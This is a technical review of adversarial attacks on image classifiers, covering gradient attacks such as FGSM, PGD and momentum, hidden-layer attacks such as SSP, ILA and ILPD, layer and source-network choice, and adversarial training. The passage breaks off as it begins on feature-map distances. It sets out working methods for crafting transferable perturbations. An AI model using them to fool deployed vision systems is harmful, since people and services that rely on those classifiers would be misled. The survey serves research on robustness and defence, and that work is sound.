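# Feature-space adversarial examples: how well they transfer and whether they make better training data

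## Adversarial examples, hidden features and the claim to be tested

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err. In image classification, the usual setting, a change too small for a person to notice makes a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. Most attacks search for a small change to the input that alters the network's output. A feature-space attack instead searches for one that alters the response of a hidden layer as much as possible. Researchers care about feature-space attacks because the resulting examples often fool networks other than the one used to compute them, and because some believe that training a network on these examples protects it against kinds of attack that were absent from its training.

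### How an attacker finds the change

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why imperceptible changes to an input can matter. Suppose the model scores an input $x$ with $n$ entries by the weighted sum $w^\top x$, and an attacker may change each entry by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker can raise the score most by moving every entry by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The increase grows with $n$ even though each change stays the same size, and an ordinary photograph has more than a hundred thousand entries. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

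The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker can change the image. The altered image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. Papers usually write the budget as a fraction of the 8-bit pixel scale, so 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 steps out of 255. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use 16/255 in their survey and benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. That budget is twice as large, and a success rate measured at one budget is little evidence of the rate at the other.

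Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write $L(f(x),y)$ for the classification loss, which is high when the network $f$ gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which direction raises the loss for each pixel, and FGSM moves every pixel the whole way at once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

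FGSM requires one gradient computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a deep network of the period misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM produced with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

FGSM relies on the loss rising in a straight line to the edge of the budget, and often it doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

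$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. The search commonly starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on the loss gradient would do much better.

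Taking many steps has a drawback when the attacker cannot see inside the model they want to fool. They must then compute the example on a source model that they do have and try it on the victim model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that plain repetition of FGSM (I-FGSM, which is roughly PGD without the random start) drops into poor local maxima and so overfits the source model. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, accumulates past gradients:

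$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients count, and $\mu = 0$ gives I-FGSM. The division keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the sum. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, the perturbation cannot exceed the budget.

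The methods differ in how often their examples fool the victim model. Examples that Dong and colleagues built on Inception v3, an image classifier, fooled the related Inception v4 in 28.2% of cases with FGSM, 22.8% with I-FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM, although I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 itself every time. Wang and colleagues found the same order with ResNet-50 as the source and VGG-16 as the victim, but the gap between MI-FGSM (57.9%) and FGSM (54.6%) was much smaller. The benefit of momentum depends a good deal on the pair of models.

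### Features, and two meanings of "feature-space attack"

All of the attacks above are output-loss attacks: they climb the classification loss, and so they need a label. To see what a feature-space attack does differently, cut the network in two at some layer $n$ and write

$$f(x) = h(\phi_n(x))$$

The feature extractor $\phi_n$ is everything up to layer $n$, and the classifier $h$ is everything after it. The activations $\phi_n(x)$ are the feature map of $x$ at that layer. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, define feature distortion as the distance between the feature maps of the clean and the perturbed input, and their attack maximises it within the pixel budget:

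$$\max_{x'} \; d\big(\phi_n(x), \phi_n(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The attacker chooses the distance $d$ and the layer $n$. The attack uses neither $y$ nor $h$, so it can be applied to unlabelled images and to networks that do something other than classification. Leaving out $h$ also means that a large distortion does not guarantee a different prediction, because $h$ may be insensitive to the direction in which the features moved.

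In the literature, perturbing hidden layers can also mean adding a vector $\delta$ directly to the activations, instead of changing the pixels, and computing $h(\phi_n(x)+\delta)$. This is called a latent perturbation. There may be no image whose feature map is $\phi_n(x)+\delta$, so the method does not produce an altered image to test on a second network. The perturbation is defined in the coordinates of one layer of one model, and it would be meaningful in another model only if the two represented images in matching ways. A pixel perturbation that distorts features, by contrast, produces an ordinary image that can be given to any image classifier.

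Latent perturbations are older than FGSM, and early results on them disagreed. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that the first work on adversarial examples regularised best when it perturbed hidden layers, in a network whose activations had a fixed range. In their own networks with unbounded activations, training increased the activations until a perturbation of fixed size became negligible. They concluded that for such networks it was usually better to perturb the input. The same problem could affect any method that measures change inside a network, since training can alter the scale of the measurement.

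### Adversarial training, and two ways it goes wrong

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues put it as a min-max problem over the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack returns. For each batch of images, the training program perturbs the images against the current parameters, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equally weighted mix of clean and FGSM losses, which cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner step. Against the strongest attacks in their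 tests, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

This formula limits what feature-space examples could contribute, because the inner maximum already covers every such example that stays within the budget. If PGD solved the inner problem perfectly, and training then brought the resulting loss close to zero on both the training set and new images, there would be nothing left to gain at that budget. Any advantage must therefore come from cases where PGD falls short, from better behaviour on images outside the training set, or from attacks that exceed the budget.

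Advocates of feature-space training point to a shortcoming of attacks that use the label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM examples from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The network scored 76.6% on clean images but 88.7% on images that FGSM had attacked with a budget of 8/255. The researchers called this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple and predictable rule, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

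Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and Naseer and colleagues count this in favour of their label-free attack. But it also vanished when the attack took many steps, so label leaking is a good argument against training on one-step FGSM but a much weaker one against training on multi-step PGD. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, accept extra steps as a remedy and object mainly to the training time. Removing the true label may not always prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it in one-step training without true labels, and attributes it to perturbations that, at some budgets, lower the loss they should raise.

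Gradient masking is harder to spot, because the accuracy figures look good rather than absurd. A model masks its gradients when they no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that do exist. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how one-step training can produce this masking. Two outcomes minimize the training loss equally well. Either no nearby image has a high loss, or such images exist but FGSM fails to find them. In the second case, the loss surface bends sharply close to each training image, so FGSM's linear approximation points in the wrong direction.

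A gap between the loss that PGD reaches and the loss that FGSM reaches reveals gradient masking. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), this gap becomes large during FGSM training and stays small throughout PGD training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven appeared robust because of a form of gradient masking.

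*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) describes two well-known remedies. One is to train on a multi-step attack such as PGD. The other is to take some of the training examples from separate, already trained models, so that the network being trained cannot influence how good those examples are. This second remedy works only because adversarial examples transfer, and it is probably the best reason to expect transferable examples to be useful in training. However, Dong and colleagues reported that momentum attacks computed on several models at once fooled networks trained this way.

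Leaving out the label does nothing by itself to prevent masking. Zhang and Wang measure distortion with the features of the network they are training, so training could in principle weaken their attack, as it can with FGSM. Naseer and colleagues measure it with a separate, fixed network, so training cannot weaken their attack in this way.

### From copying another image's features to training without labels

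Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started this line of work with a slightly different aim. They took a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$ of something else, and looked for an image close to the first whose features matched those of the second:

$$\min_{I} \; \|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

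A $\delta$ of 10 out of 255 was usually enough. The search did not use class labels, yet the network gave the altered image the guide's label for 95 of 100 random image pairs. When Sabour and colleagues tested the images on networks they had not attacked, an average of 54% still caused an error, though the wrong label was usually not the guide's.

Later attacks dropped the guide and pushed the features away from those of the clean image in any direction that worked. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) motivates this by noting that an attack on the output loss changes the prediction but leaves its effect on the internal representations unclear. In the same year, Zhang and Wang used the idea to train classifiers. Their attack perturbs a whole batch of images at once to increase the distance between the clean and perturbed sets of features, and the classifier then trains on the results. The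 attack needs no labels, but the training step still uses the true ones. In 2020, Naseer and colleagues introduced a self-supervised perturbation algorithm and a separate network that learns to clean attacked images before they reach a classifier. Neither the perturbation algorithm nor the training of the cleaning network needs labels.

### The claim in three steps

Put together, the case for training on feature-space examples has three steps, and each could fail while the others hold:

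1. At a given budget, maximising feature distortion produces examples that transfer better than those from output-loss attacks.
2. Examples that transfer better are better training data.
3. The resulting robustness extends to unseen attacks, meaning attacks of a kind that did not generate the training examples.

Naseer and colleagues come closest to arguing for the full chain. They ran I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on Inception v3. As the number of iterations increased, I-FGSM distorted features less and became less successful against Inception v4, while MI-FGSM kept its distortion. They interpreted this as evidence that distortion directly affects transfer. However, it is a correlation across two attacks, and overfitting to the source model could lower both distortion and transfer without either causing the other. They then argue that a defence should train on highly transferable perturbations to cope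 with changing attacks. Zhang and Wang reach a similar conclusion without relying on transfer. They worry that label-guided perturbations all push towards the current decision boundary and neglect other directions that matter for robustness. Their results could therefore support the third step of the chain without being evidence for or against the first two.

The first step concerns transfer across models, which is a property of an example. It is tested by giving the same perturbed image to a different network and checking whether that network also errs. The third step concerns generalisation across attacks, a property of a trained network, which is tested by checking whether the network stays accurate when the attack changes. Because both sound like "generalisation", it is easy to infer the third step from the first by mistake.

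Kurakin and colleagues found that a one-step attack transferred better than repeated attacks, but that training on one-step examples gave almost no protection against a repeated attack. They took examples that had fooled one Inception v3 network at a budget of 16/255 and tried them on a second copy trained from a different random start. Of the examples from FGSM, a one-step attack, 56% also fooled the second network, compared with 46% for repeated FGSM and 13% for a repeated attack that aims at the class the network considers least likely. They also trained a network on examples from the one-step version of the least-likely-class attack. It got about 74% right under that same attack but 1.5% under the repeated version, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training.

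That counts against the second step but doesn't refute it, because one-step attacks are also weaker on the source model, which may be why they made poor training data. A cleaner test would compare training examples that fool the source model equally often and differ only in how well they transfer.

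## Building an attack that distorts a hidden layer

An attacker can maximise feature distortion within a pixel budget by keeping most of PGD and replacing the classification loss with a distance between feature maps. Naseer and colleagues call their version Self-Supervised Perturbation (SSP). It is about the simplest attack of its kind, and most of the others add a direction to push the features in or a way to decide which features matter.

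### The SSP algorithm

SSP needs a clean image $x$, a trained network to supply the features, a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\kappa$ and a number of steps $T$. It runs as follows:

1. Add random noise to the clean image. This gives the first perturbed image, $x'_0$.
2. Pass the perturbed image through the network as far as the chosen layer $n$ and read off the feature map $\phi_n(x'_t)$.
3. Measure the distance $d$ between this feature map and the feature map of the clean image.
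4. Compute the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels of the perturbed image, and move every pixel by $\kappa$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Move any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its clean value back to the edge of the budget. Return to step 2 until $T$ steps are complete.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to

$$g_t = \nabla_{x'_t}\, d\big(\phi_n(x),\phi_n(x'_t)\big), \qquad x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x'_t + \kappa\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_t),\; x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon\big)$$

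The published algorithm writes the gradient differently, as $\nabla_x \Delta(x_t, x')$, where $\Delta$ is the feature distance. This is ambiguous, because $x$ without a prime is the clean image everywhere else in the paper. The gradient has to be with respect to the perturbed image, since that is the only image the attack can change. Adding the sign of the clean image's gradient to $x'_t$ would shrink the distortion. When the two images are close, the feature distance depends almost entirely on the difference between them, so their gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions.

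The clipping in step 5 enforces the budget but can leave pixel values below black or above white, so an implementation needs a second clip to the valid range, as in other published attacks in this family.

The name "self-supervised" is accurate for the SSP attack itself, which uses no labels. But labels did shape the features it distorts, because those features come from VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

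In the supplement to their paper, Naseer and colleagues ran SSP for up to 100 steps, against 10 for the iterative output-loss attacks they compared it with. They varied the number of steps using VGG-16 as the source and Inception v3 as the victim. MI-FGSM reached full strength within ten steps and I-FGSM grew weaker with more, while SSP kept improving. They attribute this to SSP not overfitting, because it maximises a loss measured against the clean image. That seems too strong, since a hidden layer is as specific to one network as the output is, and an attack could overfit to either. The curves do show that overfitting was not a problem for this pair of networks within 100 steps. Each step also takes less computation than a pass through the whole network, because it runs through only the first seven of VGG-16's sixteen layers with weights.

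### Why the attack needs a random start

PGD on the classification loss works without a random start because that loss nearly always has a nonzero gradient at the clean image. Feature distance, however, is zero at $x' = x$, which is its minimum. If $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, its gradient there is exactly zero. If $d$ is the mean absolute difference, which Naseer and colleagues use when they train their image purifier, the gradient there is undefined, but software normally returns zero. The sign of zero is zero, so without a random start the attack would never leave the clean image.

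Adding a little noise solves the problem by creating a small difference between the feature maps, which the gradient steps then enlarge. The noise also affects which difference the steps enlarge.

Suppose that an "image" has two pixels and that the features are $Wx$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Write $\delta = x'-x$ for the perturbation. The features change by $W\delta = (2\delta_1, \delta_2)$, whatever the clean image was, and the distortion is the length of this vector. Its gradient points in the direction of $W^\top W\delta = (4\delta_1,\delta_2)$. With a budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a random start at $(0.01, -0.02)$, the attack goes as follows:

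| Steps taken | Perturbation $\delta$ | Change in features $W\delta$ | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.01, −0.02) | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.028 |
| 1 | (0.06, −0.07) | (0.12, −0.07) | 0.139 |
| 2 | (0.10, −0.10) | (0.20, −0.10) | 0.224 |

The signs of the gradient are $(+,-)$ throughout. The second step reaches $(0.11, -0.12)$, and clipping brings it back to the corner at $(0.1,-0.1)$. Clipping returns every later step to the same corner. The first pixel affects the features twice as much as the second, but both change by the full $0.1$ because the signed step depends only on the gradient's sign, not its size.

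A start at $(-0.01,-0.02)$ has gradient signs $(-,-)$ and ends in the corner $(-0.1,-0.1)$ instead. The distortion is again 0.224. All four corners give this same value, so the starting noise determines which one the attack reaches.

The tie disappears once the pixels interact. If the zero in the top row of $W$ is changed to 0.2, the first feature becomes $2x_1 + 0.2x_2$. From the original start, the attack still ends at $(0.1,-0.1)$, where the distortion is now 0.206. The corner $(0.1, 0.1)$ would have given 0.242, but every step from this start leads away from it. More steps would not help, but a different start, such as $(0.01,0.02)$, would. An attacker who wants the largest distortion can therefore run SSP from several random starts and keep the best result.

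Naseer and colleagues want this randomness for training because they see perturbations in random directions as a way to avoid label leaking. It is less clearly useful for fooling a classifier because SSP, unlike several other attacks, does not account for which feature changes influence the rest of the network.

### Pushing the features along a guide

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) takes its direction from an adversarial example that some other attack has already made. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start with an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM, which produces an example $x'$. They record how this example changes the chosen layer, $v = \phi_n(x') - \phi_n(x)$, and then look for a new image $x''$ whose features move as far as possible in the direction of $v$:

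$$\max_{x''}\; \big(\phi_n(x'')-\phi_n(x)\big)\cdot v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x''-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The reasoning is that the first attack overfits the source model, so its direction is useful but not ideal. It would be worth giving up some accuracy in direction to make a larger change. That trade is impossible in pixel space because the budget already caps the size of the change. At a hidden layer, two perturbations of the same pixel size can change the features by very different amounts, so the attack can change the features more without exceeding the pixel budget.

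ILA needs no random start because its gradient at the clean image is not normally zero. Its objective is a dot product with a fixed vector $v$, so that gradient is $J^\top v$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. ILA needs a label only if the first attack needs one, as I-FGSM does.

In the original two-pixel network, ILA moves the features slightly farther along the guide but also changes their direction. Suppose the first attack found the perturbation $(0.1,-0.02)$, so that the guide is $v = (0.2,-0.02)$. The gradient $W^\top v = (0.4,-0.02)$ has signs $(+,-)$, and ILA moves from the clean image to the corner $(0.1,-0.1)$, which changes the features by $(0.2,-0.1)$. The distance moved along the guide rises only from 0.201 to 0.209. Most of the extra distortion is perpendicular to the guide, and the cosine between the feature change and the guide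 falls from 1 to 0.93.

A second form of the objective controls this trade-off directly by adding the length of the feature change, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the cosine between that change and the guide. Huang and colleagues began with this form and found that it transfers slightly better, but the best $\alpha$ varies by model and takes a lot of tuning. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) starts the search from the finished example $x'$ instead of the clean image, where the feature change has zero length and the cosine is undefined.

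ILA keeps only the last image that the first attack produced. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) use all the images along the way. For each step $t$ of the first attack they record the change in features, $h_t - h_0$, and the classification loss $l_t$. They then fit a linear model that predicts the loss from the features:

$$\min_w \sum_t \big(w^\top(h_t-h_0)-l_t\big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

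The fitted vector $w$ replaces $v$ as the guide. With a single recorded example, the method reduces to ILA.

Using regression to predict the loss helps very little. As $\lambda$ grows large, the direction of $w$ approaches $\sum_t l_t(h_t-h_0)$, the sum of the feature changes weighted by their losses. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, this sum gave an average success rate of 79.4% against four victim models, compared with 79.6% for the best regression and 77.5% for ILA. Nearly all of the improvement over ILA therefore comes from combining several steps.

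Li and colleagues also found that both methods worked best when guided by about ten steps of I-FGSM. Longer runs made both methods worse, even though the I-FGSM examples themselves transferred better. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, as Huang and colleagues do.

### Keeping the direction while enlarging the change

In the two-pixel example, ILA lengthened the feature change partly by bending it away from the guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, tested whether this bending weakens the attack. They used two VGG-19 networks for CIFAR-10 with identical layers up to the chosen one and different layers after it, varied the feature change, and measured the victim's classification loss. When two changes reached equally far along the guide, the one that deviated more gave a lower loss. ILA's feature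 changes had a cosine of roughly 0.90 with the guide, and shorter changes pointing exactly along it gave a higher loss.

A simple remedy would be to stretch the feature change along the guide, but there may be no image within the pixel budget that has those features. Intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) gets around this by working backwards. It requires the attack to succeed against $h$, the layers after the chosen one, using only a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the feature change that the image actually causes:

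$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\Big(h\big(\phi_n(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}(\phi_n(x')-\phi_n(x))\big),\,y\Big)$$

If a tenth of the change is enough to raise the loss, the full change points in exactly the same direction and is ten times as long. The method needs no separate guide, and it produces an ordinary image by construction. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the plain output-loss attack. The best fraction was 0.1 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 0.3 for a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The classifier is not linear, so a change ten times as long does not raise the loss tenfold, and Li and colleagues warn that very large values of $\gamma$ become unreliable.

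ILPD is an output-loss attack with a modification at a hidden layer. It uses the label to increase the classification loss, and its objective doesn't reward distortion itself. One of its results is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that distortion drives transfer. In the experiment with the paired VGG-19 networks, ILPD raised the victim's loss to 4.54, compared with 4.08 for ILA, even though ILPD changed the features less. The two networks shared their early layers, which real pairs do not, but that should have made distortion at the shared layer matter more.

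Li and colleagues offer a second explanation that doesn't involve feature size. As I-FGSM proceeds, the source model becomes very wrong about the image while the victim is less wrong, and their gradients become less similar. ILPD computes the gradient at a point where the source model is less wrong, which keeps the two gradients more similar. Li and colleagues measured this closer alignment on ten pairs of networks. In this explanation, the hidden layer is mainly a convenient place from which to correct the gradient.

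### Learning which features belong to which class

The Feature Distribution Attack gets its direction by learning what the features of each class look like. (It is different from the earlier Feature Disruptive Attack, which is also abbreviated FDA.) In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) leave the trained source model unchanged. For a given layer and class, they train a small separate network to estimate the probability that a feature map at that layer came from an image of that class. The attacker picks a target class, say "fire truck", and changes the image to raise the estimated probability of that class.

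This attack is targeted, so it succeeds fully only if the victim gives the chosen wrong label, which is much harder than causing any error. The attacker also needs labelled images and must train a separate small network for each class at each layer. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore searched for the best layers with ten ImageNet classes before training networks for all thousand.

They tried two additions. The first also lowers the estimated probability of the original class. The second, which is closest to SSP, adds the feature distortion, measured relative to the size of the clean feature map and multiplied by a weight $\eta$. It gave the highest targeted success. With DenseNet-121 as the source and VGG-19 as the victim, it raised targeted success from 15.5% to 29.0% and the overall error rate from 64.9% to 81.2%.

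The distortion term helped a surprising amount, given that its weight was only one millionth. This is probably because the class probability on the source model soon gets close to 1, where its gradient is almost zero. After that, even a tiny distortion term can determine the perturbation's direction. If so, the attack first moves the features into the target class and then pushes them as far from the original as it can.

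Two other attacks, the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), weight individual features by their estimated importance to the source model's prediction. A large change in a feature that the classifier ignores then adds little to the attack's objective. This addresses the same weakness of SSP that a guide does. NAA may be closer to ILA than it looks, because Li and colleagues point out in their ILPD paper that NAA and ILA, with some simplification, both replace the gradient at the current features with the gradient at the clean ones.

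### Choosing the source network

SSP can use any network as its source, and the choice makes a large difference. Naseer and colleagues compared VGG with AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two other convolutional classifiers. They picked these three because an earlier study compared how well their features match human judgements of visual similarity. They ran SSP at various layers of each network, took the best layer for each, and tested the images on Inception v3. The images from VGG fooled it most often.

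The supplement adds a comparison with ResNet-50, this time with Inception-ResNet v2 as the victim. VGG-16 was again the best source, an ordinary ResNet-50 was the worst, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was in between.

Naseer and colleagues suggest several reasons for VGG's advantage. One is based on style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. VGG's features are unusually good for this, and other networks become better at it after adversarial training, so VGG's early layers may already be about as robust as those of an adversarially trained network. The result for ResNet-50 fits this idea, since adversarial training made that network a better source.

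Another suggestion relies on the distinction between robust features, such as the shape of an ear, and non-robust features, such as fine texture, which help a network classify but can be altered by a small perturbation. Different networks pick up many of the same non-robust features, and Naseer and colleagues propose that distorting VGG's features destroys these especially well. This is hard to reconcile with the first suggestion, because if VGG's early layers respond mainly to robust features, distorting those layers should mostly disturb robust features. Neither suggestion was tested directly.

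Source models rank differently under the Feature Distribution Attack, which suggests that VGG's advantage is partly specific to SSP. VGG-19 was by far the worst source, with an average targeted success of 2.3% at its best layer, compared with 18% for ResNet-50 and 34% for DenseNet-121. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore dropped it from their larger tests. The two results are compatible because Naseer and colleagues counted errors of any kind rather than targeted successes, and they used a different version of VGG. In the experiments of Inkawhich and colleagues, too, the attack from VGG-19 caused 15 percentage points more errors in ResNet-50 than the best competing attack. VGG's features may be good for moving an image away from its class but poor for moving it to a chosen one.

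### Choosing the layer

For SSP on VGG, the best layer to distort was conv3.3, the third convolutional layer of the third block. Naseer and colleagues explain that earlier layers hold only low-level features, while deeper layers become too specific to the labels.

Experiments with ILA show how much can depend on the choice of layer. In 2018 Huang and colleagues attacked seven positions in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the images on DenseNet-121. Attacking the end of the third of four blocks worked best, cutting DenseNet-121's accuracy to 27.4%. Attacking one block later left accuracy at 43.2%, hardly better for the attacker than the 45.8% from plain I-FGSM. Results for earlier positions fell between these extremes but did not improve steadily with depth, since attacking the first layer worked better than attacking the end of the first block.

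Their explanation at the time was that different networks learn similar features up to some depth and then diverge, so the best layer to attack would be the last one before that point. To support this, they attacked the 256 channels of one layer separately. Attacking channels whose activations varied more across the dataset produced images that transferred better, and they argued that such channels carry more of the information that networks share. Inkawhich and colleagues similarly suggest that targeted success peaks where the features stop being specific to the task and start being specific to the model.

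By 2019 Huang and colleagues had a more detailed account, which combines three effects:

- The feature change caused by I-FGSM points more nearly in the ideal transfer direction in later layers, so it becomes a better guide.
- The rest of the network becomes shorter and closer to linear, which suits ILA's linear objective.
- In the last few layers the source model becomes *too* linear, and its decision boundary no longer resembles the boundaries of other networks.

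The first two effects favour later layers, but the third eventually outweighs them. Huang and colleagues tested the first and third. They replaced the I-FGSM guide with a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks, and results improved most in the early layers, as expected from the first effect. They also added three layers near the end of ResNet-18, and ILA lost more of its strength in the late positions when those layers were purely linear than when they were nonlinear. That fits the third effect, though adding layers changes a network in other ways too.

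Huang and colleagues propose a way to choose the layer using only the source model, so the attacker does not need to query the victim. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer and, for each run, plots how much larger the feature change is than the guide's at every layer. Some runs produce a peak at the layer they targeted, and the attacker chooses the latest layer with such a peak. For three of the paper's four source networks, this rule picked the best layer or one very close to it. For GoogLeNet it picked layer 9 when layer 3 was usually better, but the difference was only about one percentage point.

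The best layer also seems to depend much more on the source than on the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues found that, for each source, plotting attack success against layer depth gave a curve of the same shape for every victim they tried. An attacker can therefore find a good layer by attacking a second network of their own, then use that layer to attack an unknown network.

The choice of layer matters much less for ILPD. With ResNet-50 as the source, placing the split at any of the first eleven positions gave an average success rate above 53% (53.1% at the first layer), compared with 57% at the position Li and colleagues chose for their main tests. SSP and ILA may be sensitive to depth because they discard the rest of the network, so the features they distort must already contain information about the class. ILPD keeps the rest of the network in its objective and can therefore use an early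 layer. This would explain these results better than the idea that the best layer is simply the one with the most widely shared features.

### One layer or several

Results from attacking several layers at once are mixed. Naseer and colleagues tried this with SSP and reported that it added significant computation without notably increasing the success rate. In the same year, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) extended the Feature Distribution Attack to as many as five layers and found that targeted success roughly doubled.

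The two findings look like a conflict, but they mostly measure different things. Inkawhich and colleagues recorded both the targeted success rate and the rate of errors of any kind, at a budget of 16/255:

| Layers attacked | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121: any error | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121: target class | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50: any error | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50: target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
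| 1 | 90.3% | 19.4% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 95.1% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 31.0% | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 94.2% | 38.1% | 92.9% | 43.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 38.6% | 93.8% | 44.4% |

SSP aims only to cause an error, so the "any error" columns are the right comparison. The rates there rise by two to four percentage points, which agrees reasonably well with what Naseer and colleagues saw. The rise is small partly because attacking one layer already fools the victim more than 90% of the time. The gain is larger in relative terms, since the share of images that the victim still classifies correctly falls from 9.7% to 5.8% for the first pair.

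Which layers are used may also matter more than how many. With DenseNet-121 as the source, adding a second and third layer barely raised targeted success, but adding a fourth doubled it. Inkawhich and colleagues added layers one at a time, choosing whichever most improved targeted success on a separate set of images. Someone who tried two or three layers without such a search could easily conclude that extra layers are useless.

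SSP and the Feature Distribution Attack also combine layers differently. In the Feature Distribution Attack, every layer supplies a probability for the same target class, so all the layers push the image towards the same goal and on the same scale. SSP adds up raw distances with no shared goal linking the layers, and a layer with large activations can dominate the sum unless the attacker rescales it. This would be a good reason for extra layers to help SSP less, but neither study isolated this effect by comparing the two attacks on the same source network with the same set of layers.

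When the aim is just to cause errors, results with TAP, an attack that maximises the change at all layers at once, support targeting a single layer instead. Huang and colleagues used Inception v3 as the source and Inception v4 as the victim. Twenty steps of TAP reduced the victim's accuracy to 21.5%, while ten steps of TAP followed by ten of ILA at a single layer reduced it to 16.3%. The exact gap is uncertain because they had to rebuild TAP, whose code was not public.

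Adding class information from the output layer to a hidden-layer attack helps an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, but it can hinder one who wants any wrong answer. Inkawhich and colleagues added the source model's classification loss for the target class to their one-layer attack. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, targeted success rose from 19.4% to 40.3%, but the rate of errors of any kind fell from 90.3% to 84.4%.

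## Choosing the distance between feature maps

With a source network and a layer chosen, the attacker still needs a distance $d$ to maximise. Write $z=\phi_n(x)$ for the clean feature map and $z'=\phi_n(x')$ for the perturbed one, each laid out as a vector of $N$ numbers. The chain rule splits the gradient that the attack follows into two factors:

$$\nabla_{x'}d = J^\top\,\nabla_{z'}d$$

The matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and does not depend on which distance is used. The distance contributes only $\nabla_{z'}d$, which weights each feature by how much changing it further would increase the distance. SSP and similar attacks use only the sign of the pixel gradient, so only the proportions between these weights matter. Doubling or squaring the distance therefore leaves every step unchanged.

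### Mean absolute error and Euclidean distance

The two plainest choices add up the changes in individual features:

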